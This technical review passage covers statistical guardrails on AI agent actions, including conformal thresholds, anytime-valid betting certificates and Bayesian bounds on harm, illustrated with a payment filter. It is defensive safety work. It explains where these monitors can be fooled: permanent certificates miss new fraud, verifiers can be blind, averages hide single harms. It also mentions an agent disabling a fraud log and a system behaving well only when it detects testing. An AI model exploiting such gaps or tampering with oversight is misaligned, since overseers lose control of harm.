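For the payment filter, λ is the working budget, λ_safe is zero and *K* is 1, which again gives a bound of 3 on the excess. Suppose instead that one harmful payment may still be waiting in the bank's queue when the filter closes. It takes 100 steps for one harm to average out to 1%, so *K* is 100 and the bound rises to 102. When the budget is small, a short delay before blocking takes effect can make the guarantee much weaker.

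If no setting is safe, the update keeps increasing caution while the harm continues, and there is no bound. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) apply the theory to a safety filter for a robot moving among pedestrians. They have to assume a limit on the errors in the filter's predictions of where people will go, since otherwise no amount of caution might be enough. Their bound limits the gap between the predicted and true safety constraints, averaged over time, not the number of collisions.

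Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on recorded pedestrian traffic. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
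| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Always cautious | – | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

Both the robot with a step size of 50 and the planner that ignored people altogether kept well above the required average distance from people, yet still hit someone. An average over time is a poor measure of safety when even one collision is unacceptable. Larger steps prevented collisions in this scene because the robot reacted quickly enough when people came near, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would in another scene.

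### What strict control costs on stable data

An operator rarely knows whether conditions are stable, so one method that works well if they are and keeps the long-run average error on target if they aren't would be useful. Gui, Barber and Ma work out how far this is possible in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026). They require the average error to stay within a constant times *T*^−β of the target at every time *T* and for every data sequence. A larger β means stricter control, and ACI with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1.

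They then assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and compare the method with an ideal one that is based on the true distribution and errs at exactly the target rate. The comparison counts the cases in which exactly one of the two errs. The lowest number of such cases that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to √*T* when β is at most 1/2, and to *T*^β when β is larger. Even without the long-run requirement, no method can guarantee slower growth than √*T*, because it has to estimate the distribution from data. The requirement therefore increases the growth rate only when β is above 1/2.

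The turning point comes from chance variation. An ideal filter with a harm rate of exactly 1% lets through about 100 harmful payments in 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. More than a third of the time, the count exceeds the 103 that ACI allows in the earlier example. To stay within that limit, ACI has to tighten the threshold after bad luck, even if the threshold was already right, and it loosens the threshold after good luck.

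ACI with decaying steps is not the best method at any level of strictness between 0 and 1. Its cost grows in proportion to *T*^((1+β)/2) when the scores are spread fairly evenly. The table below uses these rates to show how much the cost grows when the number of cases quadruples.

| Strictness β | Best possible method | ACI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
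| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |

A simple method achieves the best rate. It recalculates the ordinary calibrated threshold after every outcome and overrides it only if the next outcome could break the long-run limit. In simulations with 250,000 steps and a 10% target, it met the limit in every run. Its cost grew more slowly than ACI's at all three strictness levels tested.

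When errors have been too rare, the original method by Gui and colleagues forces one by returning an empty set. A filter shouldn't force harm, and it doesn't need to. In their extension to limits that differ above and below the target, the looser limit determines the rate, so a company that limits only excess harm can set a strict limit without worsening the rate. After a period with less harm than the target, its filter stays at the calibrated threshold and builds up a reserve, so it rarely has to close. ACI instead loosens the threshold after such a period until harm rises to the target.

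### Tests on drifting and transferred data

Kotte also tested ACI on language models, withholding outputs whose reliability score was too low. One test imitated gradual drift by calibrating on the earlier part of each dataset and testing on the later part, with news articles ordered by publication date. A fixed threshold exceeded the risk limit in 15 of 25 configurations (60%), and ACI exceeded it in 1 (4%). Another test made difficult cases up to three times as common. The share of configurations that exceeded the limit rose from 8% to 56% with a fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with ACI.

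The hardest test moved each system to a different dataset, for example from news articles to social media posts, with a 10% limit. Both ACI and the fixed threshold failed to meet the limit on 14 of 16 transfers. Changing ACI's step size from 0.001 to 0.1 did not change that count.

The limit in the transfer test applied to the selective risk, which Kotte calls the *emitted risk*. ACI instead controls the *effective risk*, Kotte's term for the average loss when withheld outputs count as harmless. The two can differ widely, as in these results for the move from news to social media.

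| Model | Outputs withheld | Emitted risk | Effective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | 75% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 1% | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Ministral system stayed well below the 10% limit on the measure that ACI controls but exceeded it on the other measure. The largest model met the limit on both measures only because ACI withheld everything.

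The 52% effective risk in the middle row suggests a different problem, because ACI should not let a risk it controls get that high. The threshold update has the wrong sign in both Kotte's formula and pseudocode. The system releases an output if its reliability score is at or above the threshold, so the threshold should rise after an error, but the printed update lowers it. With the right sign and the option to withhold every output, ACI would have kept the effective risk below about 18% over the 1,287 test cases. The effect of the step size also fits a reversed sign. As the step size grew, the average share of withheld outputs fell from 59% to 26%, and the number of transfers with an effective risk above 10% rose from 9 to 12.

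If the experiments used the update as printed, the transfer results provide little evidence about ACI as Gibbs and Candès designed it. The improvement from 60% to 4% under gradual drift would be equally hard to interpret.

Even a correct version of ACI would probably have missed the emitted-risk limit on most transfers. The models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new datasets, so any method would have to withhold at least 33% to 82% of outputs to meet the limit. If ACI reaches its target effective risk of 10% while letting half the outputs through, the emitted risk is 20%. Kotte also ran a monitor that met the limit on all 16 transfers by withholding essentially everything.

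## Certificates that hold at every step, and the feedback they need

Adaptive conformal inference lets payments run and tightens the threshold after one does harm. A more cautious filter starts by blocking everything and loosens the threshold only once it has enough evidence that a looser one is safe. The company will want to check that evidence after every payment, but repeated checks push the error rate of an ordinary 95% test above 5%. A test built as a series of bets stays valid no matter how often the company checks it.

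### Betting against an unsafe threshold

Take one threshold τ and the hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that its average loss is at least the 1% budget. The company bets imaginary money against this hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake *b* before each payment. Once it learns the outcome, the wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + b_t(\alpha - L_t(\tau))\bigr).$$

With a stake of 0.5, a harmful payment that scores below τ multiplies the wealth by 0.505, and any other payment multiplies it by 1.005. If only the third of the first four payments is harmful and scores below τ, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.005, 1.010, 0.510 and 0.513. After one such payment, it takes 137 harmless ones to bring the wealth back to its previous level.

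Suppose the true average loss at τ is *p*. Each payment then multiplies the wealth by 1 + *b*(α − *p*) on average, which is at most 1 if the threshold is unsafe. This holds for any stakes, provided the company sets each one before the outcome. By Ville's inequality, which the Bayesian bounds in the next section also use, the wealth then has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stops if he reaches 20. No bet raises his wealth on average, so his expected final wealth is at most 1, and he can finish with 20 at most one time in twenty. The company can therefore call the threshold safe with 95% confidence once the wealth reaches 20, however many payments that takes.

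If no payment does harm, a stake of 0.5 reaches the required wealth after 601 payments. The largest allowed stake, 1/(1 − α), needs only 299, the same minimum as a one-off test, but a single harmful payment then reduces the wealth to zero permanently. If the true rate of harmful payments is 0.5%, a stake of about 0.5 is best and typically takes around 1,900 payments.

A test that can be stopped at any time tolerates fewer harmful payments than the one-off test described earlier, which accepts 4 among 999. With a stake of 0.5, the wealth after 999 payments is about 37 if 2 were harmful but only 18 if 3 were.

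### Limiting the average loss at every step

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, run one such process for every threshold. Their rule selects the loosest threshold such that the wealth has reached 1/δ both there and at every stricter threshold. It can select an unsafe threshold only if the wealth has reached 1/δ at the boundary, where the true loss is exactly α. A single application of Ville's inequality therefore covers all thresholds, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true average loss stays within budget at every step. They suggest using the method, for example, to set the cutoff of a safety classifier from labelled production data. The company can start without a calibration set, but the payments must be independent draws from one distribution.

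*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee without bets. Its method recalibrates the filter as the labelled record grows and subtracts a safety margin from the budget each time. For a 1% budget and 95% confidence, the filter blocks everything until the record holds 718 payments. The next table compares this method with the rules from earlier sections.

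| Guarantee | Harmful payments allowed among 999 | Among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 9 | 99 |
| With 95% confidence, for one calibration | 4 | 83 |
| With 95% confidence, at every size of the record | 0 | 63 |

The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log *n* / *n*). Hultberg and colleagues prove that if a fixed schedule of margins shrinks any faster, the true error rate is certain to exceed the target at some point, provided the record keeps growing and the error rate varies continuously with the threshold. A company that recalibrates every night with the ordinary 95% rule will eventually deploy a filter whose true error rate is above the target. The method also handles a shift between calibration and deployment, but only if the company knows the exact likelihood-ratio weights.

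### Conformal Selective Acting

Both methods limit harm as a share of all proposed payments, so a blocked payment counts as harmless. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) targets the selective risk instead. In its method, a payment that a threshold would block doesn't change that threshold's wealth.

The two methods treat the noise detector from earlier differently. Its average loss can be just under 1% while 5% of the payments that run are harmful. Xu and colleagues' method will eventually certify such a threshold, but under Conformal Selective Acting the wealth tends to shrink. When Khosravi and Huo ran both methods on medical exam questions, Xu and colleagues' method kept wrong released answers to 12.8% of all questions, but 20.6% of the answers it released were wrong.

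The method is meant for a specialised language model, such as a hospital's, that keeps learning after deployment. A program called a verifier checks every answer, for example against dosage rules. The filter tracks 15 thresholds and uses the most permissive one it has certified so far. Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the wealth required for certification, which is 300 when δ is 10%.

The theorem concerns the observed share of harmful cases among the *N*_T cases released by time *T*. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, at every *T*,

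$$\text{observed share} \le \alpha + \bar\nu_T + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)+\log\log N_T}{N_T}}\right),$$

where *ν̄*_T is an allowance for drift. An observed share needs some margin, since the very first release may turn out to be harmful. For a 1% budget the margin is large. The proof uses a Hoeffding-type bound, and even for a single check at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is still a full percentage point after 15,000 releases.

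The guarantee needs three premises:

- The company fixes the model, the scores and the threshold before each round's outcome, and updates them only between rounds.
- The harm rate among released cases never falls as the threshold loosens. Khosravi and Huo recalibrate the scores on held-out data to achieve this, but a later shift can undo it.
- The loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter during a period, or does so only within the declared drift.

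The last premise rules out much of what a fraudster would do. In the basic version, a certificate is permanent and the threshold can only loosen, so if a new kind of low-scoring fraud appears after certification, the filter keeps approving it no matter how many harmful payments the company reports. Adaptive conformal inference would at least tighten the threshold in response to those reports.

A second version cancels all certificates at fixed intervals and starts again. Khosravi and Huo recommend intervals of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate shift and estimate that recertifying takes 100 to 400 rounds. That estimate doesn't hold for a 1% budget. Their formula sets the stake at roughly the gap between the budget and the observed harm rate, so the stake is only about 0.01 for a threshold that lets no harm through. At that stake, the wealth needs about 56,000 payments to reach 300, whereas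 a constant stake of 0.5 would need about 1,140. The certificate is valid with either stake, so a company with a small budget should choose its own stakes.

| Method | Harm it limits | What it assumes about the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | True average loss over all proposed payments | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Hultberg and colleagues | The same | Independent draws, or a shift with known weights |
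| Khosravi and Huo | Observed share of harm among released payments, with a margin | Monotone risk and limited drift |

### Tests of Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields, with error limits from 5% to 30%. They found no violations in 480 streams. At the limits they highlight, the filter released between 29% and 72% of answers. Each stream repeated the same few hundred to few thousand questions 30 times in shuffled order, so these tests involved little shift. In another test, the models changed between rounds by learning from their own correct answers. Khosravi and Huo again found no violations, in 100 streams with limits between 15% and 40%, and the filter released more than half the answers at the highlighted limits.

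A harder test used sixteen arrangements of the questions, each run ten times. Most were meant to mislead a filter, for instance by putting the easy questions first.

| Method | Streams with a violation | Arrangements in which it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 |
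| No filter | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

The paper's own results contradict its claim that the method met the limit without refusing everything "on every cell". Three of the sixteen arrangements were in ordinary random order. Eight used medical questions with a limit of 5% or 10%, at which the method had also released nothing in the main tests. Adaptive conformal inference does badly partly because it doesn't control selective risk.

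The zeros also depend on how the paper counts violations. It ignores the first 500 released answers, although it justifies the method by arguing that a cluster of early failures already breaches a hospital's contract. On mathematics problems with a 40% limit, the method's running error rate later reached 57.7% in at least one stream. The paper doesn't count this as a violation because its bound allows a margin. Yet it reports violations in 12 of 20 streams for a fixed threshold whose error rate never exceeded 44.4% in the same test, and it is hard to see how one counting rule could give both results.

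### The outcomes of blocked payments

The verifier in these tests checked every answer, including those the filter withheld. An action filter usually gets less feedback. If it blocks a payment, nobody may ever find out whether the payment would have done harm.

According to Khosravi and Huo, when verdicts arrive only for released cases, the certificate remains valid but the filter can't loosen, because it gets no verdicts on cases between its current threshold and a looser one. A filter that starts by blocking every case would never release any, so it needs some labelled cases before launch.

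Kotte argues for a stronger limit. Suppose a procedure receives outcomes only for the cases it releases, and the stream may shift in any way. According to Kotte, if the procedure ever releases anything, it cannot guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the observed share of harm among released cases is within α at every step. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released case harmful, which is possible because the procedure must decide whether to release a case before receiving its outcome. The observed share of harm is then 100%.

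The argument is broadly correct, but it doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. Even a company that knew what every blocked payment would have done would have to decide on the next one before seeing its outcome, so the same adversary would defeat it. The conclusion that the procedure must release nothing is also slightly too strong, because a procedure that starts releasing payments with probability δ or less keeps its guarantee. And the target doesn't allow even one early error. Adaptive conformal inference, which allows three extra harmful payments in the earlier example, keeps its bound on the average loss against any sequence while seeing only the outcomes of released payments.

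A different argument does depend on feedback. Imagine two streams with identical payments and scores, one entirely harmless and the other entirely harmful. Until its first release, a filter that learns only from released payments gets the same information from both streams, so it is equally likely to release a payment in either. Any release in the harmful stream does harm, so a filter with a 95% guarantee can release a payment there with a probability of at most 5%, and the same limit then applies in the harmless stream. Earlier calibration data can't help if the shift is arbitrary. A filter that also learns whether blocked payments were harmful can tell the streams apart and release payments only in the harmless one. It still has no defence against a fraudster who waits until it starts releasing payments, so it needs a limit on how quickly conditions change as well as full feedback.

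Kotte's monitor uses full feedback. For each threshold, it computes an upper confidence bound on the average risk of all past cases that would have passed, and it releases a case only at a threshold where that bound is within the risk limit. It had no violations on the 16 transfers in the previous section because it withheld essentially everything. On easier streams it released 65% to 97% of outputs, with a limit of 10% for extracting structured data and 40% for finding names in news text.

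The monitor's confidence bound holds at every moment under any drift, but it covers only an average over the past. After a long harmless run, that average can stay within the limit while one fraudulent payment after another goes through. The theorem doesn't limit the risk of the next payment, or of the payments the monitor released under its changing thresholds.

A company can run an alarm using only the outcomes of released payments. It bets the other way, against the hypothesis that every released payment has at most a 1% chance of harm. With a stake of 10, a harmful payment multiplies the wealth by 10.9 and a harmless one by 0.9. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, which always happens if two of the first 18 payments are harmful. If the filter is safe, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the filter's whole lifetime, however the payments drift. The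 alarm comes only after harm, but the company could use it to decide when to cancel a permanent certificate.

### Judging an action without running it

A program can check a language model's answer even if the user never sees it, because the text is the same either way. Some agent actions can also be checked without being carried out. An accountant can compare a blocked invoice with the ledger and the supplier's registered bank account, which would reveal a duplicate or a wrong account number. A reviewer can read an unsent email for private data, and a company can test a code change on a copy of the project.

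The effects of other actions depend on things outside the action. For example, `make clean && make` deletes different files in different projects. Running it on a copy of the machine would show which ones, but a copy can't show what a command would do to a remote server. Some payments go to dishonest suppliers that look honest until they have the money.

Late verdicts are less harmful here than in adaptive conformal inference. The company can queue cases and update the wealth when the verdicts arrive. Waiting delays any loosening of the threshold, but the current threshold remains safe if the premises hold.

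The certificate covers only the harm that the verifier detects. Khosravi and Huo reversed up to 20% of verdicts at random, and the error rate stayed below its 30% limit. But random mistakes make a fairly safe threshold look worse than it is, which makes the filter more cautious. A verifier that always approves one kind of fraud would make a threshold look safer than it is, which would make the filter less cautious. Khosravi and Huo did not test this case.

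### Checking a random share

If judging every blocked payment costs too much, the company can judge a random sample. Xu and colleagues let the chance of a check depend on the payment, as long as that chance never falls below a known minimum. They divide the loss on a checked payment by the probability of checking it and count unchecked payments as zero. A harmful payment with a 10% chance of a check counts ten times if the company checks it, which keeps the average correct.

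The stake must then stay below about 0.1, because one discovered harm counts ten times as much. If no check finds harm, certifying one threshold takes at least 2,995 payments instead of 299. The number of checks stays at about 300, but they are spread over a period ten times as long. In simulations and on images, Xu and colleagues reached looser safe thresholds with the same number of labels by concentrating checks on the cases whose outcome was most uncertain.

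Khosravi and Huo use the same correction. On mathematics problems with a 40% limit, the first certificate came after 70 rounds on average when the verifier checked everything and after 705 when it checked a tenth. Violations rose from 1 of the 20 streams to 6, although the theorem gives the same bound for both, but 20 streams are too few to tell whether something is wrong.

Ge and colleagues (2025) study a setting closer to an action filter's, in which the true answer is revealed only if the prediction set contains it. Their guarantee also holds at every step, but only up to a final step fixed in advance, as Hultberg and colleagues note.

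If nobody can judge an action without running it, a random check means letting a blocked action run. Suppose the filter blocks 10% of payments, and 30% of those would do harm. Running a tenth of the blocked payments would then add 0.3 percentage points of harm, almost a third of a 1% budget. A company might accept that for small invoices it can recover, but not for deleting a database.

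## Bayesian bounds on the harm of a single action

A calibrated filter can keep harm to 1% of all payments and still allow a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent, because safer payments offset it in the average. To limit the risk of each payment, the company needs a harm estimate for that payment. A theory of how payments cause harm provides one, but the company doesn't know which theory is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to bound the harm that the true theory predicts, even when that theory is unknown.

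They compare the problem to a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote the correct member. If it uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, that estimate is never lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the filter also needs a rule for when a theory is implausible enough to ignore.

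The "oracle" in the title is an idealised program that has the exact posterior and every theory's predictions, and the theorems assume that the filter can consult one. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that the filter should do so for each action while the agent runs, since safety tests are spot checks and an AI system may behave well in them only because it recognises that it is being tested.

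### Averaging the theories

Suppose an invoice asks for payment to a supplier's new bank account. The company has three theories about this supplier's recent invoices.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the payment does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The supplier's clerks sometimes mistype account numbers | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| A thief has access to the supplier's email and alters most invoices | 0.01 | 0.6 |

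Write *r*ₕ(*x*) for the chance of harm that theory *h* gives action *x* after the data *D*. The obvious estimate weights each theory's prediction by its posterior:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,r_h(x) = 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.006 = 0.0087.$$

The average risk is below a 1% limit, so a filter that uses the average would let the agent pay the invoice, although the risk is above 1% under two of the three theories.

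The average is the right number for a company that trusts its prior. Across many situations with these posteriors, 0.87% of such payments would do harm if each theory turned out true as often as its posterior implies. But the payments to this supplier all depend on whether the thief theory is true, and if it is, each one has a 60% chance of doing harm.

Like adaptive conformal inference, the average corrects itself only after the company sees harm. One harmful payment raises the thief theory's posterior from 1% to 69% and the averaged harm to 42%, so the filter blocks the next payment.

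### A bound for independent data

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable, that it includes the true theory *h*\* with a prior above zero, and that no two theories on it give the observations the same distribution. A theorem of Joseph Doob then implies that the true theory's posterior converges to 1, so from some point on it is higher than the posterior of any other theory.

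The filter picks the theory *h̃* with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, *P*(*h* | *D*) *r*ₕ(*x*), and uses that theory's harm prediction as its bound. Once the true theory leads,

$$P(h^*\mid D)\,r_{\tilde h}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde h\mid D)\,r_{\tilde h}(x) \;\ge\; P(h^*\mid D)\,r_{h^*}(x).$$

The first step holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second because *h̃* has the largest product. Dividing by the true theory's posterior shows that the true harm is at most *r*ₕ̃(*x*). In the invoice example, the three products are the terms of the sum above. The thief theory has the largest, 0.006, so the filter uses that theory's harm estimate of 60% and blocks the payment.

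The theorem guarantees that the bound holds permanently after some number of observations, but it doesn't give that number. The company can't tell whether it has reached that point, because it would have to know which theory is true. How long it takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior probability and a rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

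Suppose a false theory with a harm rate of 1% has a prior of 90%, and the true theory has a prior of 10%. If the true harm rate is 20%, the two theories' posteriors are expected to be equal after about 5 payments. If the true rate is 1.5%, this is expected to take about 2,000 payments. Two theories that differ only about a command the agent never runs predict the same data, so data can't distinguish them and the theorem doesn't apply.

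### How far the true theory can fall

An agent's data are rarely independent, so in the general result the probability a theory gives an observation can depend on all earlier observations. The true theory's posterior may then never converge to 1, and a false theory's posterior may stay higher forever. But the true theory's posterior is unlikely to ever fall to a small fraction of its prior.

Let *W* = 1/*P*(*h*\* | *D*) be the inverse of the true theory's posterior, and let *z* be the next observation. Write *p*\*(*z*) for the probability that the true theory gives *z*, and *m*(*z*) for the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give it. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by *p*\*(*z*)/*m*(*z*), so it multiplies *W* by *m*(*z*)/*p*\*(*z*). If the data really come from the true theory, the expected new value is

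$$\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} p^*(z)\,W\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)} \;=\; W\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} m(z) \;\le\; W.$$

The last sum is at most 1 because the average of probability distributions is a probability distribution. So the inverse posterior does not grow on average, whatever the theories are.

For example, suppose the fraud theory from the start of this report is true, so the harm rate is 20% rather than the low-risk theory's 1%. Its prior is 10%, so *W* starts at 10. A harmful payment, which has a 20% chance, raises the theory's posterior to 69% and lowers *W* to 1.45. A harmless payment, which has an 80% chance, lowers the posterior to 8.2% and raises *W* to 12.14. The expected value of *W* after the payment is therefore still 0.2 × 1.45 + 0.8 × 12.14 = 10.

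Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting tests of the previous section, then limits the chance that *W* ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value to δ. In terms of the posterior,

$$P_{h^*}\big(P(h^*\mid D_t)\ge \delta\,P(h^*)\ \text{for all } t\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where *D*ₜ is the data up to time *t* and the outer probability is over data that the true theory generates. With a δ of 5%, the fraud theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.5%. It would take 15 harmless payments in a row at the start to push it that low, which happens 3.5% of the time if the theory is true.

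No tighter limit holds in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation. The true theory gives it a probability of δ, and the rival gives it a probability of 1. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, the observation occurs 5% of the time and lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.0505%, just above the limit of 0.05%. Both theories make the same predictions from then on, so the posterior stays at 0.0505%.

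### The weak bound

The limit on the fall leads directly to a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action *x*,

$$r_{h^*}(x) \;\le\; \max_h \frac{P(h\mid D)\,r_h(x)}{\delta\,P(h^*)}.$$

This holds because, when *h* is the true theory, the expression on the right is that theory's harm prediction multiplied by its posterior and divided by δ times its prior. The posterior is at least δ times the prior, so the result is at least the true harm, and taking the maximum over all theories can only raise it.

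If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, dividing by both multiplies the largest product of posterior and predicted harm by 2,000. In the invoice example, that largest product is 0.006, so the bound is 12, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to be below 1%, every theory's product of posterior and predicted harm must be below 0.000005. A theory with a 1% posterior would then have to predict a probability of harm below 0.05%.

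More data don't remove the factor, because the formula always divides by the original prior. Even if the true theory's posterior reaches 100%, the weak bound is 2,000 times the true harm, so an action with a true risk of one in a thousand could never pass.

### The bound over plausible theories

The filter can get a stronger bound by ignoring theories with very little posterior and using the remaining predictions unadjusted. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and consults each one whose posterior is at least a share β of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The company chooses the posterior cutoff β. The bound is the highest harm that any consulted theory predicts.

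For the invoice, the shares are 0.90/0.90 = 1 for the new-bank theory, 0.09/0.99 = 0.091 for the clerk theory and 0.01/1.00 = 0.01 for the thief theory. A cutoff of 0.02 excludes the thief theory, but a cutoff of 0.005 includes it.

| Estimate | Harm | Decision under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.87% | Pay |
| Highest among plausible theories, β = 0.02 | 2% | Block |
| Highest among plausible theories, β = 0.005 | 60% | Block |

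If β is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the filter always consults the true theory. The true theory's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior, which is more than β, and the combined posterior it is compared with is never more than 1. So the true theory always passes the test, and the highest prediction among the consulted theories is at least the true harm. (The printed proof argues for one time at a time, but the limit on the fall covers all times, so the full claim follows.)

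The next table shows how the prior of the true theory affects both bounds for the invoice when δ is 5%. The stronger bound uses a cutoff just below the permitted maximum.

| Prior of the true theory | Factor in the weak bound | Weak bound | β must be below | Stronger bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 24% | 0.025 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 200 | Over 100% | 0.005 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | Over 100% | 0.0005 | 60% |

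A cutoff of 0.02 is therefore valid only if the true theory had a prior above 40%. If the thief theory had a lower prior, a company that uses this cutoff has no guarantee against it.

Unlike the weak bound, the stronger one can become exact. Once the true theory has nearly all the posterior probability, the other theories fall below the cutoff, and the bound equals the true theory's prediction.

The comparison with higher-ranked theories ensures that the filter always has at least one theory to use. If 1,000 theories each had a posterior of 0.1%, a fixed threshold of 0.5% would exclude all of them, while the ranked rule with a β of 0.005 would keep 200. The set is also always finite. With the same β and a leading theory at 90%, it can contain at most 22 theories. But Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

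### One failure probability for every action

Both general bounds hold simultaneously for all proposed actions and all times, starting from the first observation, when the posterior is still the prior. They can fail only if the true theory's posterior falls too far, and that event doesn't depend on which actions the agent proposes. So if an agent generates 10,000 versions of an action and submits the one with the lowest estimate, the company doesn't have to divide δ by 10,000.

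The 5% failure probability, δ, applies to the whole deployment. If the guarantee fails, the filter may repeatedly underestimate the harm of one kind of action. To limit the overall chance that a given action runs and does harm, a company has to add δ to the harm limit. With a 1% harm limit and a δ of 5%, that chance is at most 6%. To get it down to 1%, the company could set both to 0.5%. With a prior of 0.01 on the true theory, the cutoff would then have to be below 0.00005.

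The bound can also flag a danger that the data can't reveal. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the fraud log records harm. While the log works, the two predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Then the agent proposes to disable the log. If the first theory has a posterior of 0.5% and gives this action a 100% probability of harm, and the second gives it 0%, the average probability of harm is 0.5% and the action passes a 1% limit. A filter with a cutoff of 0.0002 includes both theories and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a filter could stop the first attempt at tampering. After a successful attempt, the records would count as evidence against the true theory.

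### Caution and learning

A filter with a low cutoff may block actions that would provide evidence against the theories predicting harm. If the company pays the invoice from the example and no harm follows, the thief theory's posterior falls from 1% to 0.4%, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.005 stops using that theory. But that filter blocked the payment, so the evidence never becomes available unless somebody checks the account by other means. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit such overcaution, but suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

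The set of plausible theories comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a program that imitates such a mentor, called the demonstrator. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

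In a simulated example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The program starts with 531,441 equally likely models and a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client ever left. So a system that can ask a person and learn from the answer can keep working even with a tiny cutoff. The theorem that limits requests for help guarantees far less than the simulation achieved, since it bounds the sum of their cubed probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

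Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that a period of pure observation can make up for a small prior. If the true theory's posterior rises from 1% to 50% during that period, the company can treat 50% as the new prior and use a cutoff 50 times higher. The company would have to estimate the rise, since it doesn't know which theory is true.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a bandit problem, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown average rewards. Each of the 10 arms has a list of ten zeros and ones, visible to the agent, that shows which of ten features it has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all start out equally likely, so the program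 can compute the posterior exactly.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. The agent tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards, and it has at most 25 steps.

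Before each step, a filter rules out the arms whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. If it rules out every arm, the episode ends. The experiment compared four kinds of filter over 10,000 episodes. One averages over the posterior, one uses the largest product of posterior and harm, and one takes the highest prediction among plausible theories. The last, called the cheating filter, uses the true theory.

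| Filter | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory known | Almost none under a strict limit, many under a 10% limit | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over theories | None under a strict limit, many under looser ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | Few | Low |
| Plausible theories, β near 0 | Few, even under looser limits | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
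| Plausible theories, β near 1 | Many | Higher at first, but early explosions eventually reduce it |

At intermediate cutoffs, the plausible-theories filter performed about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The product filter's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards and some theories make identical predictions.

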